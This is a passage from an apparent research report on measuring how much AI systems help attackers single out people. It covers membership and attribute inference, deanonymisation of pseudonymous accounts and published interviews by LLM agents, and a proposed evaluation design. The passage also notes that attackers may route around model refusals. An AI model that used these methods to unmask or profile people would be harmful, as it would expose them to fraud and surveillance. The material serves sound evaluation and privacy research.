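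The researchers also retrained every model 12 times, changing only the random seed and using a much stricter cutoff. LiRA picked out 4,833 photographs in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. Ranking the photographs by how exposed they were gave steadier results. When the list of most exposed photographs was long enough for 368 to appear in all 12 runs, only 2,280 appeared in at least one. The researchers concluded that LiRA is more reliable for ranking records than for choosing a few with certainty.

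An attack's average success rate can also understate the risk to a few people. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which average recall was 4% at a 0.1% false positive rate. Recall for one record was 99.9%, meaning that the attack almost always detected that record in models trained on it.

Testing each record separately takes thousands of shadow models, so researchers usually pool the scores and apply one cutoff to everyone. Jälkö and colleagues show that the false positive rate then varies widely from record to record, although the average is right. In their experiments, pooling also gave a higher recall than averaging separate tests of each record. These differences matter to someone who wants to know their own risk. The pooled figure is more relevant to an attacker working down a list, who applies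 one cutoff to everyone and is unaffected by how the false alarms are distributed.

Their other criticism, which applies to both uses, is that researchers often train each shadow model on half of the same pool of data. The models then resemble each other too closely, which makes the scores look less spread out than they are. If all the variation came from the choice of data, this would halve the variance and make the distance between the two bell curves look 1.41 times as large as it is. A score with m = 1 and an AUC of 0.76 would appear to have an AUC of 0.84.

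Despite these criticisms, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) keeps recall at a 0.1% false positive rate as its main standard for privacy audits. For users who must avoid missing members, such as copyright owners, it adds a metric that fixes a low rate of missed members and reports how many non-members the attack can still rule out.

### Sensitive value inference

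Membership inference tries to determine whether a record was in the data. Attribute inference is closer to what the fraudster does, because the attacker knows some facts about a person and tries to guess another. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) studies a version called sensitive value inference, in which the attacker looks for people who have a particular, usually uncommon, value of a trait. He only has to find some of them with confidence, so he can take the top k of a ranked list.

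The researchers' main experiment used Texas hospital records. They trained a model on 50,000 patients to predict which surgical procedure a patient had, then drew 10,000 of those patients as candidates. The attacker knew everything in each candidate's record except ethnicity and wanted to find the Hispanic patients, who made up about 28% of the data.

Jayaraman and Evans compared the attacks with imputation, the ordinary statistical practice of filling in a missing value from patterns in other records. An attacker can do this without access to the hospital's model. A black-box attack adds the model's answers to queries, and a white-box attack adds what the attacker can see inside the model. In the white-box attack, they found the ten artificial neurons whose activity was most closely associated with Hispanic ethnicity and combined them into a score. The best of the ten had a correlation of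 only 0.39 with the trait.

The table gives precision in the top 100, with the enrichment factor over the 28% base rate in brackets. Both attacks also use imputation.

| Other patients' records the attacker has | Imputation alone | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% (2.2) | 60% (2.1) | 64% (2.3) |
| 500 | 39% (1.4) | 42% (1.5) | 51% (1.8) |
| 50 | 24% (0.9) | 33% (1.2) | 50% (1.8) |

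When the attacker has 5,000 records, the model adds almost nothing, and the three methods differ by less than the variation between runs. With 50 records, imputation does slightly worse than picking patients at random, while the white-box attack finds 26 more Hispanic patients in the same 100 names. The black-box attack without imputation has a precision of 28%, the same as picking at random, however much data the attacker has.

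These enrichment factors are low partly because a base rate of 28% limits them to 3.6. Jayaraman and Evans also looked for Asian people in US census data, where the base rate was about 6% and the highest possible enrichment about 17. Imputation from 5,000 records reached 91% precision, an enrichment of 15. With 500 records, its precision fell to 25%, an enrichment of about 4, while the white-box attack combined with imputation still reached 85%, an enrichment of about 14.

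Most of this would not have shown up in accuracy scores. When Jayaraman and Evans compared methods by accuracy, imputation correctly inferred the ethnicity of 72% of the Texas patients, which was no better than labeling every patient non-Hispanic.

### The non-member baseline and the precision-recall coefficient

An inference attack counts as a loss of privacy only to the extent that it beats the non-member baseline, which is how well an attacker could guess a person's trait from data that left that person out. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give the example of an attacker who uses an anonymised dataset to guess the sex of construction workers and is right 98% of the time. If 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker could have done as well by guessing "male" every time, so the correct guesses don't show that the dataset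 leaked anything.

A poor baseline can create a false alarm. Francis and Wagner describe a 2014 study of a model that set doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. The researchers concluded that the model exposed patients' private traits, because an attack was 22% more precise than guessing from how common each value was. But they had also run the attack on patients outside the training data, and it was only 3% more precise for patients in the training data than for those outside it.

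Researchers usually computed earlier versions of the baseline by removing a person from the data, anonymising the rest and running the same attack again. Francis and Wagner instead train the best predictor they can on the original data without that person. This generally gives a stronger baseline and avoids repeating the anonymisation.

Privacy researchers let the attacker decline to guess about some targets. Earlier methods required a guess about every target and averaged the results, which hides attacks that work on only a few people. In a well-known study of Netflix ratings, the researchers were highly confident of identifying only 2 of 50 people. An average over all 50 might suggest the data were safe, even though those two people were exposed.

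Francis and Wagner use "recall" for the share of targets about whom the attacker makes any guess, right or wrong. Since that differs from the usual meaning, "coverage" is a clearer name for it. Their precision-recall coefficient combines precision P with coverage C:

PRC = P × (1 − (log C / log C_min)^α)

The suggested values are 0.0001 for C_min and 3 for α. If coverage is C_min or lower, the PRC equals the coverage. If an attacker guesses about everyone, the PRC equals the precision. Guessing about only one person in ten puts the PRC less than 2% below the precision, one in 100 puts it 12.5% below, and one in 1,000 puts it 42% below. An attack with 95% precision and 5% coverage scores 0.92, slightly higher than one with 90% precision and 20% coverage, which scores 0.90.

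The last step compares the best attack with the best baseline:

anonymity loss = (PRC of attack − PRC of baseline) / (1 − PRC of baseline)

A result of 1 means the attack is perfect and the baseline is not, and 0 or less means the attacker gained nothing from the data. Francis and Wagner treat anything below 0.5 as safe and above 0.75 as serious.

One study tried 8,883 attacks on nine datasets, which it had anonymised by swapping values between records. When 80% of the values were swapped, the study's method and the earlier one both rated every attack safe. When only 20% were swapped, the earlier method rated 2,264 attacks (25% of the total) "safe" that the study's method rated "at risk" or "serious". The opposite happened in 136 cases. Even with the stronger baseline, forcing the attacker to guess about everyone would have rated as safe 17% of attacks that the study's full method rated as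 risky. There was no independent record of which attacks were dangerous, so the result shows how much the choice of method matters, but not how often the earlier method was wrong.

The anonymity loss measure suits someone deciding whether to publish a dataset, but it would badly underrate the fraudster's list. If only the names on the list count as guesses, the AI system has a precision of 2% and a coverage of 1%, for a PRC of 0.0175. Calling the oldest customers has a precision of 0.5% and a PRC of about 0.004. The anonymity loss is therefore 0.013, far below the safe limit of 0.5, even though the AI system reaches four times as many victims as calling the oldest customers does.

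Francis and Wagner also argue that nobody would bother with an attack that yields a confident guess about only one target in 1,000. That is reasonable if each target takes effort. But if an AI system can score a million people with little effort, that rate still yields confident guesses about 1,000 of them.

### The census reconstruction dispute

The most public argument about missing baselines concerned the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau had published tables of residents' age, sex, race and ethnicity for areas as small as a city block. Its researchers tested whether an attacker could use the tables to reconstruct individual records, then attach names by matching the records to other data. In 2019 John Abowd of the Bureau reported that the researchers could correctly reconstruct records for 46% of the population and identify 17%. The Bureau later estimated that, with accurate outside data,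 it could identify 179 million people, or 58%. It used these results in court to defend its plan to add statistical noise to future tables.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied in 2021 that the Census Bureau had not checked how well an attacker would do by chance. They assigned ages and sexes at random from national statistics and got a reconstruction of similar quality. Small blocks have a limited number of combinations of age and sex, so a made-up resident often matches a real one. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) objects that their figure of 57% measures the chance that a random block contains somebody of a given age and sex, which is different from identifying a person.

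In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) disputed the reconstruction itself. He argued that a practically infinite number of record sets would fit the published tables, and that each would attach different names to the reconstructed records. He saw no reason to believe the Bureau's figure of 179 million unless most of those sets produced the same matches.

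The Bureau also reported how precisely the attack could infer race and ethnicity. Francis showed in 2022 that an attacker could infer them even more precisely by assuming that everyone in a block belonged to its largest group, so by that baseline the published tables exposed nobody.

Average accuracy can also hide errors about people in smaller groups. If 27 of the 30 people in a block are white, guessing "white" for everyone is 90% accurate but wrong about all three of the others. In its revised analysis, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), the Bureau therefore concentrated on people outside their block's largest group and compared the attack's precision with that of statistical guesses about them. It used the difference as a minimum estimate of how much privacy people lose by being in the census.

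According to Francis and Wagner's summary of the new results, the attack could infer race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population. That is far below the original claims but still about 900,000 people. They suspect that even this overstates the risk, because the Bureau assumed that an attacker would ignore the names and exact addresses he already had. Surnames help predict whether someone is Asian or Hispanic, so guesses that used them would be a harder baseline for the attack to beat.

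### Population statistics and privacy

The baseline dispute depends partly on whether a good statistical guess is a breach of privacy at all. Francis and Wagner start from the principle that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of someone who is not in it, provided that person is independent of the people who are. This is a principle behind differential privacy, the best-known mathematical definition of privacy. For example, a survey showing that most construction workers are men does not violate the privacy of a construction worker who never took part. Some researchers call such inference "science" rather than a privacy breach.

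*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) sets a stricter test. Under it, membership inference is a real threat only if it reveals more than population statistics already do, and does so with near certainty. The test requires at least 95% precision at a 10% base rate, so that the person can no longer plausibly deny being in the dataset. To meet it, recall must be at least 171 times the false positive rate. At the fraudster's base rate of 0.1%, recall would have to be about 19,000 times the false positive rate, and for his list it is only about 20 times. Plausible deniability may protect someone accused of being in a dataset, but it doesn't protect a customer from a fraudster who is willing to call on a 2% chance of being right.

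Jayaraman and Evans see a privacy risk when a model reveals statistics that were not already public. They point out that a person harmed by an inference has no reason to care whether it came from their own record or from a general pattern. The source does affect the remedy. A person may be able to prevent a leak from their own record by withholding it, but this does not help when the leak comes from what the model learned about everyone. In that case, the developer has to limit access to the model or what it reveals.

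The two ways of counting gave very different results when the researchers trained a second version of the Texas hospital model with differential privacy. In one test, the white-box attack had a precision of 49% for patients in the training data and 48% for patients outside it. By the usual privacy measure, being in the training data therefore increased patients' exposure by about one percentage point. But when the attacker had only 50 records of his own, the same kind of attack had a precision of 46%, compared with 24% for imputation. Using the model, he could identify 22 more Hispanic patients in a list of 100, even though it revealed almost nothing about who was in its training data.

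An evaluator measuring uplift therefore doesn't have to decide whether a statistical guess is a breach of privacy, but she does need a different baseline. Francis and Wagner assume an ideal guesser with access to all the original data except the target's record, and say this is not meant to describe a real attacker. For uplift, the baseline has to be a particular attacker's, because the benefit depends on how many records the attacker already has. The hospital model gave 26 extra hits in 100 to someone with 50 records, but only about two to someone with 5,000.

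## What current AI systems achieve on these measures

Researchers who study identity usually report precision and recall at strict cutoffs, while those who study traits such as age or income usually report an average accuracy. The evidence that AI systems can produce a useful ranked list is therefore much stronger for identity than for traits.

### Linking accounts to people

Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models unmask pseudonymous accounts. They needed accounts whose owners they already knew, and they did not want to expose anyone who was really anonymous. For some tests, they used people who had publicly linked two of their own accounts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and checked whether a model could match the accounts. In others, they split one person's posts into two profiles and treated these as separate accounts.

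In the test closest to a real attack, an AI agent with web access received descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstained on almost all the others, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On Reddit, the agent named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five incorrectly. Among 36 people who had posted in a forum about software careers, it named only nine correctly and one incorrectly. The researchers think this group was harder to identify because many of the career posts never mentioned an employer or a project.

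An agent that either names someone or abstains produces only one precision figure and one recall figure. Lermen and colleagues also built a system to measure how the two trade off. It compares each profile with a fixed pool of candidates, picks the best match and gives it a confidence score. A stricter cutoff on that score leaves fewer names, but a larger share of them are correct.

| Test | People to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method, 99% precision |
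|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | 89,000 | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| One Reddit film community to others | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Older Reddit posts to newer ones | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The older method adapts a technique that researchers once used on Netflix ratings. In the last test, a cutoff at 90% precision gives the attacker about 3,365 correct matches and 374 wrong ones, while a cutoff at 99% gives about 1,920 correct matches and 19 wrong ones. If wrong matches do the attacker little harm, he will prefer the longer list.

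The LinkedIn test contains enough detail to estimate targeting uplift. At 99% precision, the system makes about 450 guesses, of which 445 are right. The older method's first choice was right for only 5.1% of the 987 people, so it could not have found more than about 50 of them in any 450 guesses. The uplift over that baseline is at least 395 people. Nobody measured how many people a skilled investigator would have found in the same pool, so the uplift over a human is unknown.

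The film test was much harder because the system could use only people's opinions about films. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had discussed just one film in both profiles, but 48.1% for the 241 people who had discussed ten or more. This group made up 2.5% of the people in the test but accounted for about 14% of the correct matches.

Recall at 99% precision is sensitive to a few errors. With 445 correct names, the system can make only four or five mistakes, so one or two confident errors can shift the cutoff substantially. In a separate analysis with the same 89,000 candidates, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% recall at 99% precision, compared with 45.1% in the other analysis. At 90% precision, recall differs by only one percentage point between the two analyses.

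The source of the confidence score also matters. In the test on older and newer Reddit posts, a simple measure of similarity between profiles was barely better than chance at telling which people had any match. The researchers then had a model compare proposed matches two at a time and ranked the matches by the results, as in a chess tournament. This raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%. But when they used the same method on the film data with a weaker model, recall at 90% precision fell by more than half. An evaluator who tries only one way of ranking could badly underestimate a system.

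### Larger pools and missing matches

A real attacker may have to search millions of accounts. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 90% with 10 candidates to 55% with 89,000, a drop of about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in candidates. If that trend continues, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. A similar extrapolation for the test on older and newer Reddit posts gives about 35% with a million candidates. Lermen and colleagues call these projections coarse, and the Reddit projection is for a pool a hundred times larger than the largest they tested.

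The other difficulty is that many people have no second account to find. Let π be the share of accounts with a true match in the pool, and let r be recall among those accounts. Let w be the share of them that the system matches to the wrong person, and let f be the share of accounts *without* a match for which it names somebody anyway. Then

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

Lermen and colleagues used this formula to estimate how well a simpler version of their system would perform when matches are rare. They report at least 9% recall at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. A calculation for a million accounts shows that the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds.

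One hundred of those accounts have a match, and at 9% recall the system finds nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it can name only one wrong person. Even if it never names the wrong person for the 100 accounts with a match, it can name somebody for only one of the 999,900 accounts without one, so f can be at most about one in a million.

The test included 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the system named nobody for all 5,000, the true value of f could be as high as 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, at 95% confidence. That rate would add about 600 wrong names to the nine right ones, reducing precision to 1.5%. The test therefore can't distinguish a precision of 90% from one of 1.5%. Confirming 90% would take about three million such accounts.

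This probably also explains why the estimated recall levels off near 9%. Once the system names nobody in the sample of 5,000, the formula uses zero for f, and π cancels out. The researchers present their conclusion as a conjecture. The sample is large enough to be useful in less extreme cases. If one account in 100 has a match, the same calculation gives a precision of at least 60%.

A list of 609 names with nine correct ones would still be about as good as the fraudster's list, which has 20 victims in 1,000. But the attacker could treat the names only as leads to check, not as identifications.

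### Anonymous interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals, including 125 scientists, described how they use AI. The company had removed some identifying details. Four groups of researchers have since tried to identify the interviewees.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had a model pick out the 24 scientists who seemed to mention a published work, then had an agent search for each publication. The agent was very confident about seven, and Li confirmed six of them by hand. Some of these were single-author theses, but a paper with several authors only narrows the search. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

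Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had identified nine, with two wrong names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports that applying Li's method to all 1,250 interviews turned up verifiable evidence of identity for 53, counting cases where it led to a small group such as a paper's co-authors. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) also searched all 1,250 and found 43 matches, accepting a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs.

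The success rates range from 3.4% to 27%, mostly because the first two studies used interviews that looked easy. An attacker would also select easy interviews, since a model can skim them all cheaply and run expensive searches only on the promising ones. The number of correct matches is unknown in all four studies because Anthropic did not publish the interviewees' names. Agreement between runs doesn't confirm a match either, since a model could name the same wrong person in all four runs.

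Wen and Li had a model write 822 fictional interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to public pages about their work. In a blind test, human readers could not tell these interviews from real ones. The researchers then asked 15 model configurations to identify the subjects. The best five, which included two models anyone can download, each identified 47% to 48% of the subjects.

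Those models often proposed several names for one interview, so most of the names were wrong. Among the six strongest configurations, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct. Of the names that a model marked as "high" or "very high" confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. Kimi K3, one of the downloadable models, still proposed a name at one of those confidence levels for 39% of the interviews.

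The same confidence label can indicate different accuracy in different models. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked "very high" were right 97% of the time, but those it marked "high" were right only 44% of the time. Without web access, Kimi K3 gave confident names less often, for only 12% of interviews, with precision still above 93%. DeepSeek-V4 Flash kept giving confident names without web access, and the precision of its "very high" names fell from 99% to 55%. An attacker or evaluator therefore has to check each model's labels against known answers before relying on them.

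Three of the models identified between 15% and 28% of the subjects without web access. Many of the subjects were journalists, filmmakers and company founders, who probably appeared in the models' training data. Wen and Li warn that their results do not apply to the general population. Every interview in their test was also with a real person, so there was always someone to identify.

Professors were the easiest to identify. Averaged across all configurations, the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors. Precision was 90% for professors but 48% for actors. These figures imply about six confident wrong names per 100 interviews in each group. That supports an argument by Lermen and colleagues, who expect their measured recall to overstate recall for ordinary users but see no reason why the system should name more wrong people among them. Precision can still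 fall a long way, as it did for actors, because the system names fewer people correctly while the number of wrong names stays about the same.

Some low scores reflect a refusal to answer. Wen and Li repeated the test with an instruction not to identify anyone, using 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.5% to zero, but its searches still brought up the subject's name in 62% of the interviews. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 Mini (released in April 2025) identified 42% of the subjects in the same interviews, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95%.

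### Guessing ordinary traits from text

*Beyond Memorization* (2023), the best-known study of trait inference, tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles. Researchers read the profiles and recorded any of eight traits they could work out, such as age, income and place of birth, and the models then guessed the same traits. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex, at 98%, and least accurate on income, at 63%.

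Those percentages cover only the 1,066 traits that the human readers were fairly certain about. Eight traits for each of 520 people would make 4,160, so the test left out about three quarters of the possible questions, presumably because most of those posts revealed too little. An attacker ranking a whole population would have to score those people too. The readers also inferred the "right" answers themselves, so the test measured how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human.

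Because real profiles are private, later studies mostly use SynthPAI, a dataset introduced in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024). It contains 7,823 comments by 300 invented Reddit users and covers the same eight traits, none of them rare or especially dangerous to reveal. *Beyond PII* (2025) called it the only public dataset for this purpose. According to *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), it has 700 trait labels, its creators removed explicit clues, and its users have written much less than real Reddit users.

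*Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025) gives SynthPAI results for eight models. *GraphProfiler* compares three ways of using GPT-4o on SynthPAI and also includes a test on 208 real Reddit users whose age and sex appeared in the labels beside their usernames. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) uses people's real ChatGPT histories with identifying details removed. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) gives GPT-4o only the names of 303 EU residents.

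| Study | What the model was given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* | SynthPAI comments | 68% to 84% correct, depending on the model |
| *GraphProfiler* | SynthPAI comments | 87% to 89% correct, depending on the method |
| *GraphProfiler* | Real Reddit histories | 85% correct on age and sex; a simpler method reached 92% |
| *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* | Real ChatGPT histories | F1 of 0.51 for age bracket, 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country |
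| Staufer and Morehouse | A name | At least 60% correct on 11 of 50 features |

These results are all averages, and calculating targeting uplift from them would require a score for each person and a baseline. The models in the table are also well behind the best current ones.

The baseline matters a lot for the last row. The 11 features include gender, languages spoken and sexual orientation. A first name usually reveals gender, and guessing "heterosexual" for everybody would probably be right more than 60% of the time. Staufer and Morehouse point out that GPT-4o also did well on traits that are less common worldwide, such as blue eyes, but blue eyes are much more common in Europe, where all the participants lived. A fairer baseline would be a guess based on the person's name and country.

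AIMS's *SynthPAI*, a page from a Stanford research group, comes closer to what an evaluator needs because it publishes 18 models' graded answers to each question about 294 of the invented users. Each model ranks its guesses about each person but doesn't rank people against each other. An evaluator with the full lists could, for example, sort people by how high "low income" appears in each list, but this would produce only a few broad groups. The evaluator also couldn't use the share of low earners among the invented users to estimate their share in a real population.

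### Whether confidence is a guide to traits

The best models in the identity tests were more often right when they were more confident, but there is evidence that this can fail when models infer traits. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge the age of a text's author. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Many of the errors came from treating a formal or casual style as a sign of age, and the researchers had written one passage specifically to mislead models that do this. The result covers one narrow task, and ordinary posts may contain better clues.

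*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) had models predict which post a particular person would "like" next. Without extra training, the models were inaccurate and very confident in their mistakes. An overconfident model can still rank its guesses well. If it reports 99% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, sorting by confidence puts the correct guesses first. The researchers recommend training that makes the confidence figures more accurate, but warn that it would also make it easier to profile real people.

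### Depression, gambling and fraud

eRisk, an annual competition to detect mental health problems from people's online writing, provides the clearest published results on how often the people ranked most likely to have a sensitive trait actually have it. Teams decide whether each user is at risk and also rank the users. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry for depression that did poorly at classifying users but well at ranking them. The team's best system flagged every depressed user, but only 24% of the users it flagged were depressed, and the team came eighth out of 12. Yet when the same system ranked users after reading a single message from each, all of its top ten were depressed.

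The enrichment factor for that top ten is at least about nine, because no more than about 11% of the users were depressed. That limit follows from the results of two other teams, which had a recall of 100% with a precision of 11%. If the base rate was exactly 11%, nine is also the highest enrichment the test could show, so the result can't show how well the system would do with a much rarer trait. Ten names is also a small sample. Even with all ten correct, the 95% interval for precision extends down to about 69%, and the system's top ten fell to eight correct after it had read 100 messages.

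The teams ranked differently depending on the measure. The HU team's best yes-or-no decisions had an F1 of 0.75, almost twice the 0.39 that Marmol-Romero and colleagues achieved as the SINAI team. But in the rankings made after 1,000 messages, only four of the top ten people in the HU ranking that the paper lists were depressed, compared with all ten in one of SINAI's. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.73 in the latest round. That figure measures the yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't show how accurate the top of the ranking was.

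*SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2023* (2025) reports a similar result for problem gambling from an earlier entry by the same group. Only 11.5% of the users the system flagged were problem gamblers, but all of the ten it ranked highest were. These systems did not need a powerful model. The one that ranked depressed users well after one message used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019.

The published rankings include no keyword-search baseline, so it is still unclear how much the AI added. Marmol-Romero and colleagues trained their system partly on posts from a Reddit forum about depression, so it may have learned to recognise people who discuss their depression openly. An attacker could find many of those people with a keyword search.

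The evidence on susceptibility to fraud is much thinner. *Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a vulnerability score from a 2020 survey of 4,596 US adults and 450 scam reports by Reddit users. It reports that the score separated victims from non-victims much better than two existing indexes. However, one of those indexes rates software flaws and the other rates the social vulnerability of whole communities, so neither is a strong baseline for identifying individual victims. The new score also counts a person's past experience of scams, which makes existing victims easier to identify.

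None of the studies described here measured how well AI can find people who will fall for a future scam. To do that, researchers would have to score people first, wait, and then count how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring people lost money. For political dissent, the misuse reports on Iranian and Chinese operators show that governments already use AI to choose whom to watch, but they don't show how often it chose the right people.

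## Designing an evaluation that measures targeting uplift

To measure targeting uplift, an evaluator has to count how many of the people an attacker seeks are on his list with the AI system's help, and how many would be there without it. She can do this in six steps:

1. Name the attacker and define the people he seeks.
2. Fix the population, the base rate and the list budget.
3. Find people whose traits she may lawfully know.
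4. Have the AI system score them.
5. Rank the same people with a baseline method.
6. Report both counts, with their uncertainty and cost.

This procedure is a proposal. Its measures come from drug discovery, medical screening and privacy research, but the combination is untried.

### The attacker and the people he seeks

The description of the attacker should be specific enough that two evaluators would build the same test from it. "A criminal looking for vulnerable people" is too vague because it leaves almost every detail unspecified. The example of the fraudster with a stolen customer file specifies the population, the list budget and the trait. The description should also include what the attacker already has, such as birth dates or past messages, because that determines what he could do without the AI system.

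The trait has to be something the evaluator can check, such as whether a person has sent money to a stranger, rather than a matter of opinion, such as gullibility. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against outcomes that are easy to score but don't match the ability in question. A questionnaire about trust could have this problem, because it would measure how well the system predicts people's answers, which may differ from how well it predicts what they do.

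She may not know the base rate, but she can calculate results for several. Suppose a cutoff passes a share r of persons sought and a share f of everyone else. In a population of N people with base rate b,

persons sought found = b × N × r

list length = N × (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The evaluator measures r and f once and then varies b, much as the Bayes enrichment factor lets a chemist use any mix of molecules. This works only if the people sought are just as easy to spot when they are rarer. A narrower definition of the trait changes r as well as b, so it needs a new test.

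### Ground truth and consent

Few sensitive traits come with labels that an evaluator may use. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) attributes the shortage to privacy regulations, consent requirements and rules on sharing data.

One solution is to recruit volunteers who disclose the trait and let a model read what they have written. *Beyond PII* recruited people through the survey platform Prolific to study what models could infer about them, with ethics board approval and participants' informed consent. An evaluator studying fraud can't deceive people to see who pays, but she could ask past victims for messages they wrote before the fraud, since later messages might mention it. Those messages may also include the words of friends and relatives who have not consented.

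Scoring volunteers first and then waiting to see who is defrauded would test prediction better. But a reasonably precise test requires about 1,400 victims, and if one person in 1,000 is defrauded in a year, an evaluator would need 1.4 million volunteers to observe that many in a year.

An evaluator can get ground truth for identity from people who have publicly linked their accounts. When Lermen and colleagues hid such links, they removed web addresses, social media handles and code repositories but kept employers, demographics and interests, because real pseudonymous accounts reveal those clues. Their university's ethics board approved the study, and they released neither the matching code nor the processed profiles. The same method could work for traits such as religion. An evaluator can delete people's open statements of their religion and test the system on the rest of their posts, although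 these people probably mention religion more often than others of the same faith.

An evaluation can use synthetic profiles to avoid exposing real people. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) describes a set of 50 invented users with 500 posts and 1,569 images. A model generated a hidden profile with 28 attributes for each user and put clues to it in ordinary posts, and seven people then revised the images. In a survey with 104 valid responses, people rated the profiles between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5 for authenticity and distinguished real images from synthetic ones with a weighted accuracy of only 44%.

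But even if each synthetic profile is realistic, the set may not resemble a real population. Those 50 users reveal nearly 16 attributes each, whereas many real people post nothing related to the trait an attacker wants. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* cites research showing that populations written by language models can underrepresent some groups, repeat stereotypes and vary less than real people do. *Whose Personae?* (2025) also finds that experiments with synthetic personas reflect real demographics poorly. The reduced variation matters because, in the two-bell-curve model, a slightly narrower spread of scores removes most of the people being sought from the top of the list. Synthetic profiles are therefore useful for checking that a scoring method works, but not for estimating how many people it would find.

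Whichever source she uses, the known persons sought may differ from the random sample in ways unrelated to the trait. Membership inference research on large AI models had the same problem. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that an attacker could separate members of the training data from non-members in existing test sets without consulting the model. In some test sets the two groups came from different dates, and in others from slightly different collection procedures. Even groups that matched on average could differ in their outliers, which is a serious problem here because a short list consists of outliers.

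*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) checks for differences between its samples by repeating its test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. Anything the blind model detects must come from those differences, so only what the original test detects beyond that counts as a leak. An evaluator of targeting could similarly build a blind ranking from details that should not reveal the trait, such as message length and account age. Suppose she recruits fraud victims through a support charity and everyone else through a survey company. If the blind ranking places 1% of the victims above a cutoff but only 0.1% of the random sample, an enrichment of ten, then much of the AI system's apparent success may come from how she recruited people.

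### Scores and refusals

The evaluator should ask the system for a fine-grained number or have it compare people in pairs, because labels such as "high" and "low" leave too many people tied. The best method varies by task, so she should try several. But if she tries them all on the same people and reports the best result, she will overstate what the system can do. Lermen and colleagues avoided this by building separate datasets for tuning their method and for the final test.

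An evaluation should count refusals separately. Lermen and colleagues dropped 83 users from one dataset because the model classed their posts as inappropriate and refused to summarise them. This matters little when the task is to match accounts, but in a test for a sensitive trait, the people whose posts trigger refusals may be the easiest to recognise. The m = 1 score puts only 1.8% of the people sought in the top 1,000 of a million, so a model that refused to score the most revealing 2% could lose nearly every hit and appear harmless in the test.

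An attacker may be able to get around the model's refusals. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can block this kind of misuse, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. An evaluator should therefore report two results. The first should place people the model refused to assess at the bottom of the list, to show what the safeguards achieve. The second should follow a serious attempt to avoid refusals.

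### The core measures

The main result is h, the number of persons sought in the top k. Three further measures compare it with the baseline and with the attacker's costs:

targeting uplift = h with the AI system − h with the baseline

uplift ratio = h with the AI system / h with the baseline

cost per person found = (N × cost of scoring one person + k × cost of acting on one person) / h

If scoring a customer costs one cent and a call costs $5, the fraudster spends $1,000 on scoring and $5,000 on calls, or $300 for each of his 20 victims. Calling the oldest customers first needs no scoring and costs $1,000 for each of five victims. The AI system's list costs less per victim than the oldest-first list only if scoring costs less than 15 cents a customer. At $1 a customer, it would cost $5,250 per victim, slightly more than the $5,000 for random dialling. An agent that costs $1 to $4 per person,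 like the one Lermen and colleagues tested, would therefore cost too much to rank the whole file, though he might use it to check the top of a cheaper ranking.

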